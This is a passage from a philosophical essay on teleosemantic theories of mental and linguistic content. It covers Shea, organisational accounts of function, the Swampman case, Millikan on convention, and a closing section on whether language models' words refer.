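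On Shea's view, not every robust outcome involves representation. A frog whose brain has been destroyed can still wipe irritants off many parts of its body, but if it does this through a set of simple reflexes, it represents nothing. Still, Burge would not accept content that adds nothing to an explanation, and Shea's own case for the cluster rests on how much representations explain. Shea therefore has to say that the cases where representations explain the most justify the category, and that the simplest cases belong to it because they have the same structure.

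### Survival as a source of functions

Paul Griffiths objected to theories that base functions on survival because many adaptations make survival less likely. Males of some small Australian marsupials put so much effort into a single mating season that they greatly increase their risk of dying. Shea can easily accommodate this, because natural selection alone gives the males' behaviour a function. A more serious worry is that persistence might give functions to too many things.

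Dupre (2020), in *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, gives the example of earthworms, whose burrowing improves the soil for them. Natural selection may well have favoured this too, so a better test is a case in which only persistence is at work. One such case would be a single bacterium with a new mutation that makes it tumble away from an industrial chemical. No ancestor did this, and we can suppose that the bacterium cannot learn. Once it has escaped the chemical a few times, avoiding the chemical is one of its stabilised functions under Shea's definition.

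But the escapes have not changed how the bacterium behaves. Shea acknowledges that survival makes everything an organism does more likely, whereas learning makes one behaviour more likely. Survival therefore explains why this bacterium still exists, but not why it tumbles instead of swimming on. Sober's point about natural selection is stronger here, because one bacterium's survival involves nothing like the cumulative selection in Neander's reply.

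Shea can at least separate the tumbling from the bacterium's useless habits, since the useless habits have not contributed to its survival. But the hardness of Kingsbury's rocks also contributes directly to their survival, and only Shea's restriction to organisms excludes them. Organisms continually rebuild themselves and rocks don't, which is a reason for the restriction, but Shea takes the category of organisms from biology without defining it. Rupert, too, thinks persistence raises questions nobody has yet addressed. Shea could drop persistence and lose little, since natural selection or learning already covers nearly every real example.

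### Does content depend on the explainer?

Shea's account would face a problem with the frog even if he dropped persistence. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, accepts that the state in the frog's visual system correlates with flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects, but argues that the frog exploits all three correlations equally. Shea prefers the third because it gives the simplest explanation of how frogs get nutrients. But simplicity is something theorists want from an explanation, and if we use it to choose between the candidates, content depends partly on our interests. Egan accepts this conclusion. She thinks the internal states are real, but that attributing content to them is only a convenient way of describing what they do.

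Shea replies that the right candidate is the one that causally explains the success. Suppose a rat finds food after setting off from a place in a maze that happens to have a black dot on the floor. One of its place cells correlates both with being at that place and with being near a dot, but only the place helps explain why the rat found food. Similarly, frogs survived because there was food where they aimed their tongues, not because the food was black.

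This is a good reply to the suggestion that the frog represents small dark things. As Shea admits, it doesn't decide between flies and nutritious flying objects, but that uncertainty is about what the cause was rather than about our interests. The chain of causes is a greater difficulty. Moving its arm helps a macaque survive only by getting it a grape, and getting the grape helps only through digestion and a rise in blood sugar. Shea needs a reason to stop at the grape that does not depend on our interest in what monkeys do. Robustness might supply one, if monkeys get grapes in a wide range of conditions and the later effects vary more, but this would have to be shown in each case.

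Egan also argues that Shea's cluster can provide the whole explanation without any mention of content. For example, we can say that an internal state correlated with food and that this helped the frog to eat. Shea answers that we need the history of stabilisation, not just correlations, to tell which outcomes count as successes. But Egan could cite this history too without mentioning content.

Calder and Lee, in their review of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, are not convinced that Shea's theory by itself establishes that representations are real in the strong sense he wants. Heemskerk, in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content against Egan. Shea's best response is that content is the relation that explains the stabilised outcome, so anyone who cites that relation is already citing content under another name. In the same way, someone who says that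 a pipe burst because the H₂O inside it froze has explained the burst in terms of water.

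## Functions without a selection history

Shea treats an organism's survival as one of several sources of functions. On organisational theories, this kind of self-maintenance is the only source. On these theories, a heart has its function because of what it does for the body that keeps it alive, and it would have the same function if natural selection had played no part in its history. If content depends on such functions, whether evolution or learning produced a state may not matter to its content.

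### Closure and differentiation

A candle flame helps to keep itself burning. Its heat vaporises the wax and keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, and the rising air draws in oxygen and carries away waste gases. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, call this circular dependence *closure*. They think closure explains why a process exists, since the burning continues because of the heat it produces. They also think it sets a standard for the process, since the flame will go out if the burning doesn't produce enough heat.

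However, the parts of a flame don't have functions. A flame may contain many different chemicals, but they all contribute in the same way, by producing a single flame. Functions also require *differentiation*, meaning that the system itself produces distinct structures that help maintain it in different ways. In a living cell, for example, the membrane keeps the right concentrations of chemicals inside, while DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement.

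On this account, a trait T of a system S has a function if and only if:

1. T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S;
2. the organisation of S helps to produce and maintain T; and
3. S is differentiated.

The heart meets all three conditions. By pumping blood, it brings nutrients to the cells, removes waste and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity steady. The body builds the heart and keeps it alive. It also produces many other organs, which contribute in other ways. Oxygen helps maintain the body too, but the body doesn't produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional.

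A trait can have a function even if the organism could live without it. Blind people survive, but much of what sighted people do to stay alive depends on their eyes. A person who loses their sight has to find another way of living, which Mossio and colleagues call another "regime of self-maintenance". On their account, a trait can also have secondary functions in more complex regimes. A nose warms and moistens air, but it may also have the function of holding up glasses. Selected-effects theorists treat that use as a lucky accident.

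The two theories usually assign an organ the same main function, because the effects that keep bodies alive today are mostly the ones that selection favoured in the past. They differ over organs that no longer do what they evolved to do. On the selected-effects theory, such an organ still has its old function, while Mossio and colleagues say only that it *had* that function. They think a statement about an organ's function should describe something about how the organism works now.

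Reproduction is a harder case for Mossio and colleagues, because sperm do nothing to maintain the man who produces them. They accept that reproductive traits have no function for the individual, but suggest that these traits help to maintain a larger system made up of successive generations. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno 2011) takes up this idea. But if sperm have a function because earlier sperm produced the men who make sperm today, we are explaining a trait by what earlier traits of the same type did, as the selected-effects theory does, but without appealing to competition.

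### Bickhard on detecting error

A heart has a function but doesn't represent anything. In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard tries to show how representation can develop from self-maintenance. A candle flame can do nothing about a shortage of wax, but some bacteria can respond to their conditions. They keep swimming when they are moving towards more sugar and tumble when they are moving towards less. Bickhard calls such systems "recursively self-maintenant" because they continue to maintain themselves by changing what they do as conditions change.

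Swimming helps the bacterium only in some surroundings. Bickhard says that when it swims, it *functionally presupposes* that it is in such surroundings. He means that swimming can't serve its function elsewhere, not that the bacterium has a belief about where it is. If an experimenter replaces the sugar with a sweetener that triggers swimming but has no food value, the presupposition is false. Bickhard regards this kind of presupposition as a minimal form of representation.

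A frog has more to choose from. There might be a fly to its left, another to its right and a worm in front of it. To choose between them, the frog needs internal states that indicate what it could do, such as flick its tongue to the left and eat. A state like this also prepares the frog for what should happen next. If the frog flicks its tongue and catches nothing, its internal processes do not continue in the way it was prepared for. The frog can register this difference and change what it does.

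Bickhard calls this *system-detectable error*, and thinks a theory of representation must allow for it because otherwise no animal could learn from its mistakes. On his account, the frog only has to register whether its own processes went as expected. It doesn't need to step outside itself to compare its representations with the world, which sceptics argue we would have to do to check ours, and never can.

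Bickhard extends this to more complex contents by linking many possible actions. A child can turn a toy block over to see the back, or fetch it from the toy box in the next room. These possibilities remain connected when the child drops the block or puts it away, but not when someone burns it. On his account, which he adapts from the psychologist Jean Piaget, the child represents the block through this lasting network of possible actions.

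Bickhard objects that Millikan and Dretske make content depend on past events, so the animal has no access to it. Dretske held that learning gives an indicator control over behaviour *because of* what it indicates. Bickhard replies that this cannot be a causal "because", since only an outside observer can tell what the state indicates. His reply seems too strong. An animal can learn from a bad outcome without comparing the content of its state with the world. When the bird in Dretske's example learned to avoid monarch butterflies, what its state indicated mattered only indirectly, by explaining why a foul taste followed.

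Bickhard also needs to say whether self-maintenance or preparation determines a state's content when the two disagree, since his account appeals to both. Suppose the frog catches and swallows a plastic bead that feels just like a fly. Everything happens as the frog was prepared for, but the bead does nothing to keep it alive. If the frog's state is correct only when acting on it would help to maintain the frog, then the frog has made a mistake without noticing. Bickhard can accept this, because he only requires that animals can *sometimes* detect their errors. But if the content depends on what the frog was prepared for, its state was correct, and it represented something to swallow rather than food.

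On either reading, he does not distinguish learned content from evolved content. He says the link between what a frog detects and what it is prepared to do might be learned or "hard-wired". An innate state and a learned state that prepared the frog for the same events in the same way would have the same content.

### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson described the best-known objection to historical theories in 1987. He imagined that lightning strikes him in a swamp, destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns nearby matter into an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends on a history of selection or learning, Swampman doesn't believe, want or perceive anything at the moment he appears.

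Many people find this hard to accept. Bickhard makes a similar point with an example of Millikan's, a lion that comes into existence by chance and is identical to a lion in a zoo. Its organs would have no selected functions, even though they work exactly as the zoo lion's do. Bickhard concludes that selected functions are *epiphenomenal*, meaning they make no difference to how anything works.

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman's states have no content. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, illustrates their reasoning with a man who has a heart attack just as his duplicate appears, clutching its chest. The man's heart is malfunctioning because it is supposed to pump blood and is failing to. But it's unclear what the duplicate's "heart" is supposed to do. We naturally compare it with a human heart, but we could also imagine a species for which this behaviour was normal.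 Likewise, nothing determines what the duplicate's visual system is supposed to detect, or therefore when it would be mistaken. An organisational theorist could answer that the duplicate will soon die unless its heart pumps blood, whichever species we compare it with.

Others reply that our intuitions about Swampman don't matter. Papineau compares teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H₂O. We can imagine a world in which some other liquid fills the rivers and quenches thirst, but this doesn't show that water isn't H₂O. Teleosemantics is likewise a theory of what representation is in actual creatures. Papineau admits that real creatures like Swampman would seriously threaten the theory, especially if there were many of them.

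There may be real cases that are less dramatic. Bickhard points out that a new trait must be useful before selection can favour it. Suppose that a mutation gives a moth an internal state that occurs when a bat is near and makes the moth dive. The moth survives, and its descendants inherit the state. On the selected-effects theory, the state has no function in the first moth but acquires one in later generations, even though it does the same thing in all of them. Garson accepts this, because he thinks the first benefit of a new trait is a lucky accident. This is reasonable for functions, since the benefit doesn't explain why the first moth has the trait. It's harder to accept for content, since we would explain the first moth's escape in the same way as its descendants'.

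Shea takes the intermediate position that Swampman's states have no content at first but acquire it once he starts interacting with the world and learning from the results. If he reaches for a glass and gets a drink, and this makes him more likely to reach for glasses in future, getting a drink becomes one of his functions. Millikan and Neander disagree. According to Lalor, they think Swampman can only "replica-learn", because real learning requires perceptual and cognitive abilities with an evolutionary history.

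Lalor thinks that content could arise even faster than this. In his example, Swampman appears just as Lalor is about to shoo away a fly, so Swampman raises his hand too. If there is also a fly near Swampman, he will follow it with his eyes and keep waving at it, and Lalor claims that by then Swampman's states are about the fly. Lalor still requires some contact with a particular environment. Swampman's states would not be about anything if something moved him from planet to planet before he could finish perceiving the insects on any of them.

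Lalor accepts that content depends on structures whose reason for persisting gives them a function. Shea's example of learning fits this principle well because the drink changes what Swampman is disposed to do. The fly explains why Swampman keeps waving, but not why he still has a brain that makes him wave at flies. A single encounter may not be enough to give his states a function.

On Bickhard's theory, Swampman's organs have functions as soon as they start keeping him alive. It is less clear whether they do on the theory of Mossio and colleagues, which requires the body to produce and maintain its own heart, because lightning produced Swampman's. But within minutes his body will have helped to keep his heart alive. If maintaining the heart is enough, his organs acquire functions about as quickly on this theory as on Shea's.

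### A dilemma for ahistorical theories

Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that theories of content cannot easily avoid history. His main targets are Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay. Schroeder bases functions on regulation, so a toad's state represents prey if the system that produces it would correct any mismatch between the state and the presence of prey. Nanay's theory covers only representations that directly guide action. Such a state represents the size of a cup, for example, if carrying information about that size would contribute to the organism's fitness. Both theories rely on dispositions, because they appeal to what would happen in certain circumstances.

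A thing can keep a disposition even when something prevents it from showing. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. In other cases the surroundings change which dispositions a thing has. A knight in armour is not vulnerable, though he would be without it. Hundertmark asks whether an animal's actual body and environment are more like the armour or the cling film.

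Theories that define functions without a selection history may imply that animals lose their representations too easily. A blindfold prevents the visual system from correcting its states to match the world. On Schroeder's theory, a blindfolded person's visual hallucinations would therefore have no content. Nanay's theory has a similar problem. It implies that an animal in a breeding programme where nothing it does can affect its fitness has no representations to guide its actions, but the animal clearly still acts.

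If the body and environment are instead like the cling film, we have to ask what would happen under standard conditions, such as healthy eyes, working muscles and enough light. Hundertmark argues that the most plausible way to identify these conditions is to ask how the organism works when everything functions "as designed". But design is a historical notion, and for organisms it refers to natural selection or something like it. The theory would then depend on history and could no longer give Swampman's states content when he first appears.

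Hundertmark thinks this dilemma arises for any theory of content that meets two conditions. The theory must require particular representations, or the systems that produce or use them, to have certain dispositions. And whether these dispositions show must depend on the rest of the brain, the body or the environment. He doesn't discuss organisational theories, but Bickhard's seems to meet both conditions. Suppose that an injury has paralysed the frog's tongue. Trying to flick it would not feed this frog in any environment, so if we take its actual body as given, its state would not be correct under any condition. If we instead ask what would happen with a working tongue, we need to explain why a working tongue is the standard for this frog.

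Bickhard could appeal to what the frog is prepared for. An injured frog may still be prepared to swallow a fly and to register that none has arrived. This preparation depends on how its nervous system works now, so it doesn't require history. But the appeal gives the frog's state only content that the frog can check, and such content doesn't distinguish a fly from a plastic bead. The appeal also fails if the injury leaves the frog unable to register what its tongue has done.

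Mossio and colleagues, who offer a theory of function, need to explain how a heart that has stopped pumping can be malfunctioning, since it no longer helps to maintain the body. They answer that functions belong to types of trait within classes of systems. A person's stopped heart is malfunctioning because the person belongs to a class whose members have hearts that pump blood. Their theory is not about content, but a theory of content based on their functions would face a similar problem.

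Hundertmark considers this move from individuals to types the most promising way out of the dilemma, but it requires some way to decide which type an individual belongs to. Using ancestry would bring back history. Mossio and colleagues instead classify systems by how they are organised, so that every member of a class must have a minimum set of processes. This works for a blind person, who still has all the processes that human life requires. But they regard blood circulation as indispensable for humans, so a person whose heart has stopped would, strictly, no longer belong to the class that makes the stopped heart a malfunction. Including the person because they belonged to the class a minute ago would again appeal to history.

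The body's reaction may also reveal a malfunction. Mossio and colleagues say that when a part malfunctions, the system has to compensate for it or shift to another regime. Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, make the organism's adaptive regulation central to their account of malfunction. If one kidney fails and the other grows to compensate, that growth is a present sign that something is wrong. This approach is less helpful when the body doesn't react to a failure.

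### History in disguise

In *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Garson claims that all the leading theories of function that seem to avoid history rely on it somewhere. He holds that a theory of function must distinguish functions from accidents and allow for malfunction, and he argues that these theories can do so only by appealing to the past.

Boorse bases a trait's function on its typical contribution to survival and reproduction within a species. Neander objected that if a disease became common enough, failure would be typical, and nobody would count as diseased. Boorse replied that "typical" means typical over a long period, perhaps thousands of years. Garson thinks this reply makes the account depend on history, which it was supposed to avoid.

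John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter hold that a trait's function is what it tends to contribute to survival in the creature's natural habitat. They say that if the habitat suddenly changes, the old one remains the natural habitat for a while, so the icy Arctic would still be the polar bear's natural habitat for some time after the ice melted. Garson takes this to suggest that a natural habitat is roughly wherever the species has recently done well. He thinks Cummins's followers face the same problem as Boorse, because they identify a malfunctioning part by comparing what it does with what such parts typically do.

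Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, replies that Garson has misread Boorse. For Boorse, a function is a contribution to one of the organism's goals. History enters only when he defines a *normal* function, which he needs in order to explain disease. Conley argues that a theory need not derive malfunction directly from its definition of function. This may be a good defence of Boorse, but it is less useful to a teleosemanticist, who explains misrepresentation as a failure of function. If we need history to say when a function has failed, we also need it to say when an animal misrepresents something, even if the definition of function doesn't mention history.

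Garson classes Peter McLaughlin's organisational theory as historical. Mossio and colleagues' claim that a heart is there because it pumps blood seems historical too. A heartbeat can't explain why the heart exists at that moment, but it can help explain why the heart is still alive a few minutes later, so the explanation refers to earlier beats of the same heart. This makes organisational functions more like learned functions than they first appear, since both depend on what has happened during an individual's life. But learning favours some behaviours over others, and survival doesn't, as Shea acknowledges about persistence.

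### Useless habits and machines

Many learned behaviours don't help to keep anyone alive. For Shea, when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates its own reward centres, learning still gives the lever-pressing a function. Mossio and colleagues apparently can't say this, because pressing the lever doesn't help to maintain the rat. The two views apparently differ in the same way about a person who has learned to play solitaire.

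An organisational theorist could treat the habit itself as a self-maintaining system. Pressing the lever stimulates the brain, which strengthens the connection that makes the rat press again. This loop has closure, but it seems no more differentiated than a flame. The theorist could instead use Mossio and colleagues' weaker sense of contribution, in which a trait contributes to a system if the system's *specific* organisation would not exist without it. A rat that spends its days at a lever would certainly be organised differently without the habit. But so would a person with a nervous tic if they lost the tic, and it seems wrong to conclude that the tic has a function. In *Against Organizational Functions* (2017), Garson argues more generally that organisational theories attribute functions too freely, and that three attempts to solve this problem all fail.

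Bickhard can add that the rat is prepared for the stimulation that usually follows pressing the lever. If someone disconnects the lever, the rat can register that the stimulation hasn't come. Its state can therefore be false, and the rat can detect the error. But this explanation relies entirely on what the rat is prepared for. Self-maintenance may explain why the rat is still alive, but it doesn't help determine what the rat's state represents.

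Machines raise the opposite problem, since they can have sophisticated internal states without maintaining themselves. Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work. Shea's machine, which learns where its power source is, would not meet their conditions, because it doesn't produce or repair its own parts. Bickhard distinguishes systems that must be active to keep existing from those that last until something disturbs them. An animal is of the first kind, but the machine could sit switched off for years. It would not be self-maintaining in his sense, so on his theory its states would apparently not represent anything, whatever functions its designer intended its parts to have.

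Yet the machine could detect an error. If someone moved the power source, the machine could register that it wasn't charging and start searching again. Now suppose we connect it to a workshop that uses its stored power to make new parts for it, and the whole arrangement comes to maintain itself. The machine still finds its power source in the same way, but Bickhard would now have a reason to say that its states represent where the power source is. He objects to selection histories because they add functions without changing what an animal does, but self-maintenance doesn't change how the machine searches either.

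## Cultural copying and linguistic convention

The word "salt" is still in use because people keep learning it from one another and saying it. Millikan thinks this sort of copying can give a word a function, much as inheritance gives a heart its function. If she is right, a word can get its meaning from a history that is neither genetic nor confined to one person's learning.

### Families of copies

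Millikan calls items a *reproductively established family* if they share a feature because it was copied, directly or through a series of copies, from the same original or originals. Her test for copying, which is close to Kingsbury's, is whether the later item would have been correspondingly different if the earlier one had been different. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, Millikan applies this test to behaviour. If a girl shakes hands as her parents do, her handshake counts as a copy of theirs whether she imitated them or they trained her. Gestures that two strangers happen to invent independently do not belong to one family, however similar they are.

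Different customs can use an identical gesture, as when people raise a hand to vote or to ask to speak. According to Millikan, a particular raised hand belongs to whichever custom supplied the earlier hand-raisings it was copied from. The same test distinguishes the word "bat" for the animal from the word "bat" for the club used to hit a ball.

To find the direct function of a word, we have to ask what earlier uses did that explains why people still use it.

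### What keeps a word in use

In *An Evolutionist Approach to Language* (1979), Millikan first proposed a joint explanation of why language forms and hearers' responses to them survive. Speakers would give up a form if hearers never responded to it in a useful way, and hearers would stop responding if they never benefited from it. The *stabilising function* of a form is the effect that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it. Millikan compares this to the way a mother's nipple and an infant's mouth evolved to fit each other, except that in language, learning takes the place of natural selection.

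For the word "salt", the explanation goes like this:

1. Today's uses of "salt" are copies of earlier uses, so they form a family.
2. Earlier uses often led hearers to do or believe something about salt, such as pass it or look for it in the right place.
3. Speakers kept using the word because it had this effect. Hearers kept responding because they found salt when they wanted it, or pleased someone who did.

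The word "salt" has the function of directing hearers to salt, because doing so has kept the word in use. Someone who says "salt" when she means sugar has therefore used the wrong word.

The indicative form, as in "The salt is in the cupboard", also has its own function, which Millikan says is to make the hearer believe the sentence. Speakers benefit because they often want people to know things, and hearers benefit because speakers tell the truth often enough. Believing that the salt is in the cupboard will help the hearer in the usual way only if the salt is there, so the sentence is true only if the salt is there. The function of the imperative form is instead to get hearers to do something.

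A form doesn't need to succeed every time. *Millikan, meaning and minimalism* points out that hearers often don't believe what they are told or do what they are asked. Speakers also lie, flatter and show off. *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language* (2000) uses Millikan's general framework but rejects her view of language. It says that explaining language only by such further uses would be like explaining wings by the benefits of escape or finding food without mentioning flight. Liars rely on the usual function of the indicative, since a lie works only if the hearer believes it.

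A speaker's purpose can conflict with the function of her words. Millikan imagines someone who says "Open the door" only because she wants the hearer to set off a booby trap above it. Her words still have the function of getting him to open the door, and she has told him to open it. By contrast, someone who sarcastically calls a film thrilling hasn't told anyone that it is thrilling, perhaps because sarcasm is a conventional device that overrides the normal function of the words.

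The philosopher Paul Grice held that a speaker communicates by intending to produce a response in the hearer, partly by getting the hearer to recognise this intention. Millikan thinks this requires too much of communicators. A dog that waits at the door and a person who says "Open the door" both do something whose function is to get someone to open it, but the dog presumably doesn't intend anyone to recognise its intentions.

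Millikan also says that a hearer who believes what someone tells him is following a convention. She argues that speakers would stop making statements if nobody ever believed them, so belief is part of the pattern that people reproduce. Her view allows that we can understand a sentence without believing it, because she doesn't think anyone has to follow a convention.

A more serious limit of this account is that it doesn't explain what gives beliefs their content. It may tell us that an indicative sentence has the function of producing the belief that the salt is in the cupboard, but not why that belief has the content it does. Papineau's explanation of the vervet monkeys' eagle call doesn't have this problem, because the monkeys that hear it simply look up. But most human sentences affect what people do through their beliefs, so the functions of sentences cannot fully explain content.

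### Precedent or mutual expectation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often cite language and money as examples of convention. People can't have created their first language by agreement, since they would have needed a language to agree in. David Hume thought that languages arose gradually, "without any explicit promise".

David Lewis explained how this could happen in *Convention* (1969). He began with *coordination problems*, in which people need to fit their actions together and could do so in more than one way. Suppose that two people lose their telephone connection. If both call back, both get an engaged tone, and if both wait, nothing happens. We can give each of them a payoff of 1 if they reconnect and 0 if they don't:

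| | The other person calls | The other person waits |
|---|---|---|
| You call | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| You wait | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two of these outcomes are equally good, so neither person can work out what to do from the payoffs alone. But if the original caller always calls back, the problem disappears. On Lewis's account, a regularity like this is a convention if people in the group conform to it, expect one another to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do. There must also be another regularity that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

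In Millikan's *Language Conventions Made Simple*, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce partly because of the weight of precedent, rather than because it works better than the alternatives. The pattern doesn't have to be regular, and people don't need any particular reasons for following it.

Lewis's and Millikan's accounts differ on whether wearing white for tennis is a convention. Millikan says it is conventional in many circles, even though nobody cares whether you do it. It is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because players don't need to match and so have no coordination problem. Millikan counts it as a convention if players wear white because earlier players did. She would not if white had caught on only because it is cooler in the sun.

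This could just be a disagreement about how to use the word "convention". A more important difference for language is what people have to know. Millikan points out that everyone might learn to drive on one side of the road simply to avoid oncoming traffic, without knowingly following a convention. Similarly, a small child who asks for salt expects to get some, but she may have no view about what other speakers expect of one another. Lewis allows for tacit conventions, so he could say that the child's knowledge is tacit. But the child's experience of asking for things and getting them seems enough to explain why she keeps using the word.

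Lewis better explains why people don't switch to a word they prefer. Someone who started calling salt "zab" wouldn't get any salt, because hearers don't expect the word. Millikan can accept this, since she thinks speakers rely on hearers' settled habits, but she denies that speakers must have beliefs about those habits. Her account is less precise than Lewis's, though. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that she requires some compliance with a convention but doesn't specify how much.

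Lewis also explains convention by appealing to beliefs and preferences, which already have content. This is no problem if we only want to explain how sounds come to express thoughts. But a teleosemanticist who wants to explain content itself would have to explain separately how those beliefs and preferences get their content.

### Selection, biased copying and deference

Copying alone doesn't show that a word has been through anything like natural selection. Suppose workers in a noisy workshop have two names for a new tool. People often mishear one and bring the wrong tool, so workers gradually stop using that name. The other name spreads because hearers bring the right tool. This is selection in the strict sense, because the names' different effects cause people to copy one more than the other.

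Suppose instead that both names are equally easy to hear, and apprentices adopt whichever one the foreman uses. Researchers on cultural evolution call this *biased copying*. The foreman's choice may replace the other name, but not because it works better. Learners can also *guide* what they pass on, for example by deliberately shortening a name to make it easier to shout. Someone designed that improvement, although selection may then help the shorter name spread.

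A name that spread through biased copying can still have a function. Once everyone uses it, apprentices go on using it because it gets them the right tool. Even if there is no rival name, they will sometimes mispronounce this one or use it for the wrong tool. These mistakes usually fail to get them the tool they want, so few people copy them. Selection may therefore help to keep the name in use even if it played no part in the name's spread.

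An apprentice may also use the name without being able to tell the tool from a similar one. He means whatever the foreman would call by that name. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe Hilary Putnam's example of a person who can't tell elms from beeches. If she points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. This kind of *deference* helps settle what one person's word refers to, but it isn't selection, because it doesn't make any word more or less common.

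It isn't always clear what counts as copying a cultural item. Cao argues in *Memetic Reproduction* that not every new occurrence of a cultural item can be an act of reproduction. Someone who says "salt" forty times in a week has presumably not learned the word forty times. Millikan can trace all forty uses back to the people who taught the speaker the word, which is enough to explain the word's function. But anyone who wants to measure how quickly a word is spreading has to decide whether to count uses or speakers.

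### Reading

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people inherit some of their cognitive mechanisms from their culture, as well as the beliefs those mechanisms produce. Reading is the clearest example. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and few people could read until the last few centuries, so genes specifically for reading have had little time to evolve. Yet practised readers recognise words automatically, and learning to read changes how part of the brain's visual system responds to print.

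Millikan traced the function of reading to evolved mechanisms for learning. If Heyes is right, reading also has a cultural history. A teacher trains a child to read much as she does. If she read a different script or read from right to left, the child would learn to do the same. Reading therefore counts as copied by Millikan's test, which allows copying through training. People keep teaching it because it lets them get information from marks on a page, so that is plausibly its function.

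It is harder to show that reading itself developed through selection. We would need evidence that people once read in different ways, and that learners copied some ways more often because they worked better. Scripts and teaching methods have varied, but people deliberately designed many of them. Heyes extends her claim to imitation and to understanding other minds, which is more controversial because these abilities could be old enough for genes specialised for them to have evolved.

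### Harmful customs, changing words and private thoughts

A custom can last even though it harms the people who follow it. For centuries, families in parts of China bound their daughters' feet, partly because they thought it would help the girls marry. If this is why families kept copying the custom, its function was to make daughters marriageable, despite the pain and injury it caused. A selected-effects theory is consistent with this, because a function doesn't have to be good for anyone overall.

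A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't send copies to ten friends persists because it gets people to copy it, so this may be its function. But that function doesn't determine what the letter means. It means that bad luck will follow because its words and sentence forms mean what they do elsewhere, and those forms survive because they are useful to speakers and hearers. The threat is false, and it helps the letter spread. Other customs may have no function at all. Millikan accepts that people copy many patterns blindly.

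The meanings of words also change. "Awful" once meant inspiring awe, and "bully" was once a term of affection. If a word's function depended on the first uses in its family, people who call the weather awful would still be saying that it inspires awe. Millikan can avoid this result by counting only the recent history, as Godfrey-Smith proposed for biological functions. "Awful" now means very bad because speakers have been copying that use.

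When someone first called a merely bad thing "awful", her use still had the old function of describing it as awe-inspiring, along with whatever purpose she had in saying it. If others had not imitated her, the new use might have remained a mistake or a joke. It became correct as more people copied it. There was probably no exact moment when this happened, so for a time it may have been unclear what some uses meant. That seems to me realistic, not a problem for the theory.

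Cultural copying doesn't explain the content of some private thoughts. Suppose a woman notices that a certain smell in her cellar comes before a flood, and never tells anyone. Nobody taught her to expect a flood when she smells it, and nobody will copy her. Papineau gives the same account of content for public signals and mental states, so he can say that her expectation represents a coming flood. But its function must come from her own learning or from the mechanisms that made the learning possible. Cultural copying may have given her the word "flood", and perhaps some of her ways of thinking about floods, but it didn't give her the connection between the smell and the flood.

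### Whether a language model's words refer

A language model learns statistical patterns in a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Many people doubt that its words refer to anything, because a model that has learned only from text has never seen or touched what the words are about. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this is not a good reason for doubt, though they don't claim to have shown that the words do refer.

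In one thought experiment, a student named Luke reads a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved this, he has said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is really true of Gödel. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because its history leads back to him through other people's uses. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name in it would refer to nobody, because it would have no such history.

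The text a language model learns from also has this sort of history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore conclude that if the model belongs to our linguistic community in the relevant sense, its use of "Peano" refers to Peano. They leave open whether it does belong, and whether it needs even a slight intention to use words as the community does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models have none. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker he heard it from. If he hears about Napoleon and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark, he is no longer referring to the emperor. But this example shows only that a new intention can give a name a new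 use, not that the old use needs a further intention to continue when there is no such decision.

The argument from ambiguity seems better. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that if a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. She could mean the animal even if everyone else can see a cricket bat there. They conclude that when a language model outputs "A bat is a mammal and can fly", there is no fact about what "bat" means. We find the sentence informative because we treat it as though a competent speaker had written it.

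Millikan's account gives a different result, although she wasn't writing about language models. For her, a raised hand is a vote if it was copied from earlier votes. Similarly, the model's "bat" plausibly belongs with earlier uses of the word for the animal, because it depends on texts about flying mammals. If those texts had used another word, the model would probably have used that word too, whereas changes in what people wrote about cricket would have made little difference. This history can distinguish the two meanings without the model intending either one.

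But earlier uses of a word don't always settle what it refers to in a new sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss the sentences "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. Earlier uses of "she" and "her" show how pronouns work, but not which woman these ones refer to. If a person wrote the sentences, we could ask the writer whom they meant. If a language model wrote them and the context didn't help, there might be no answer unless the model had something like an intention, which would depend on its internal states. Some of the model's sentences could therefore be partly indeterminate even though most of their words had ordinary meanings.

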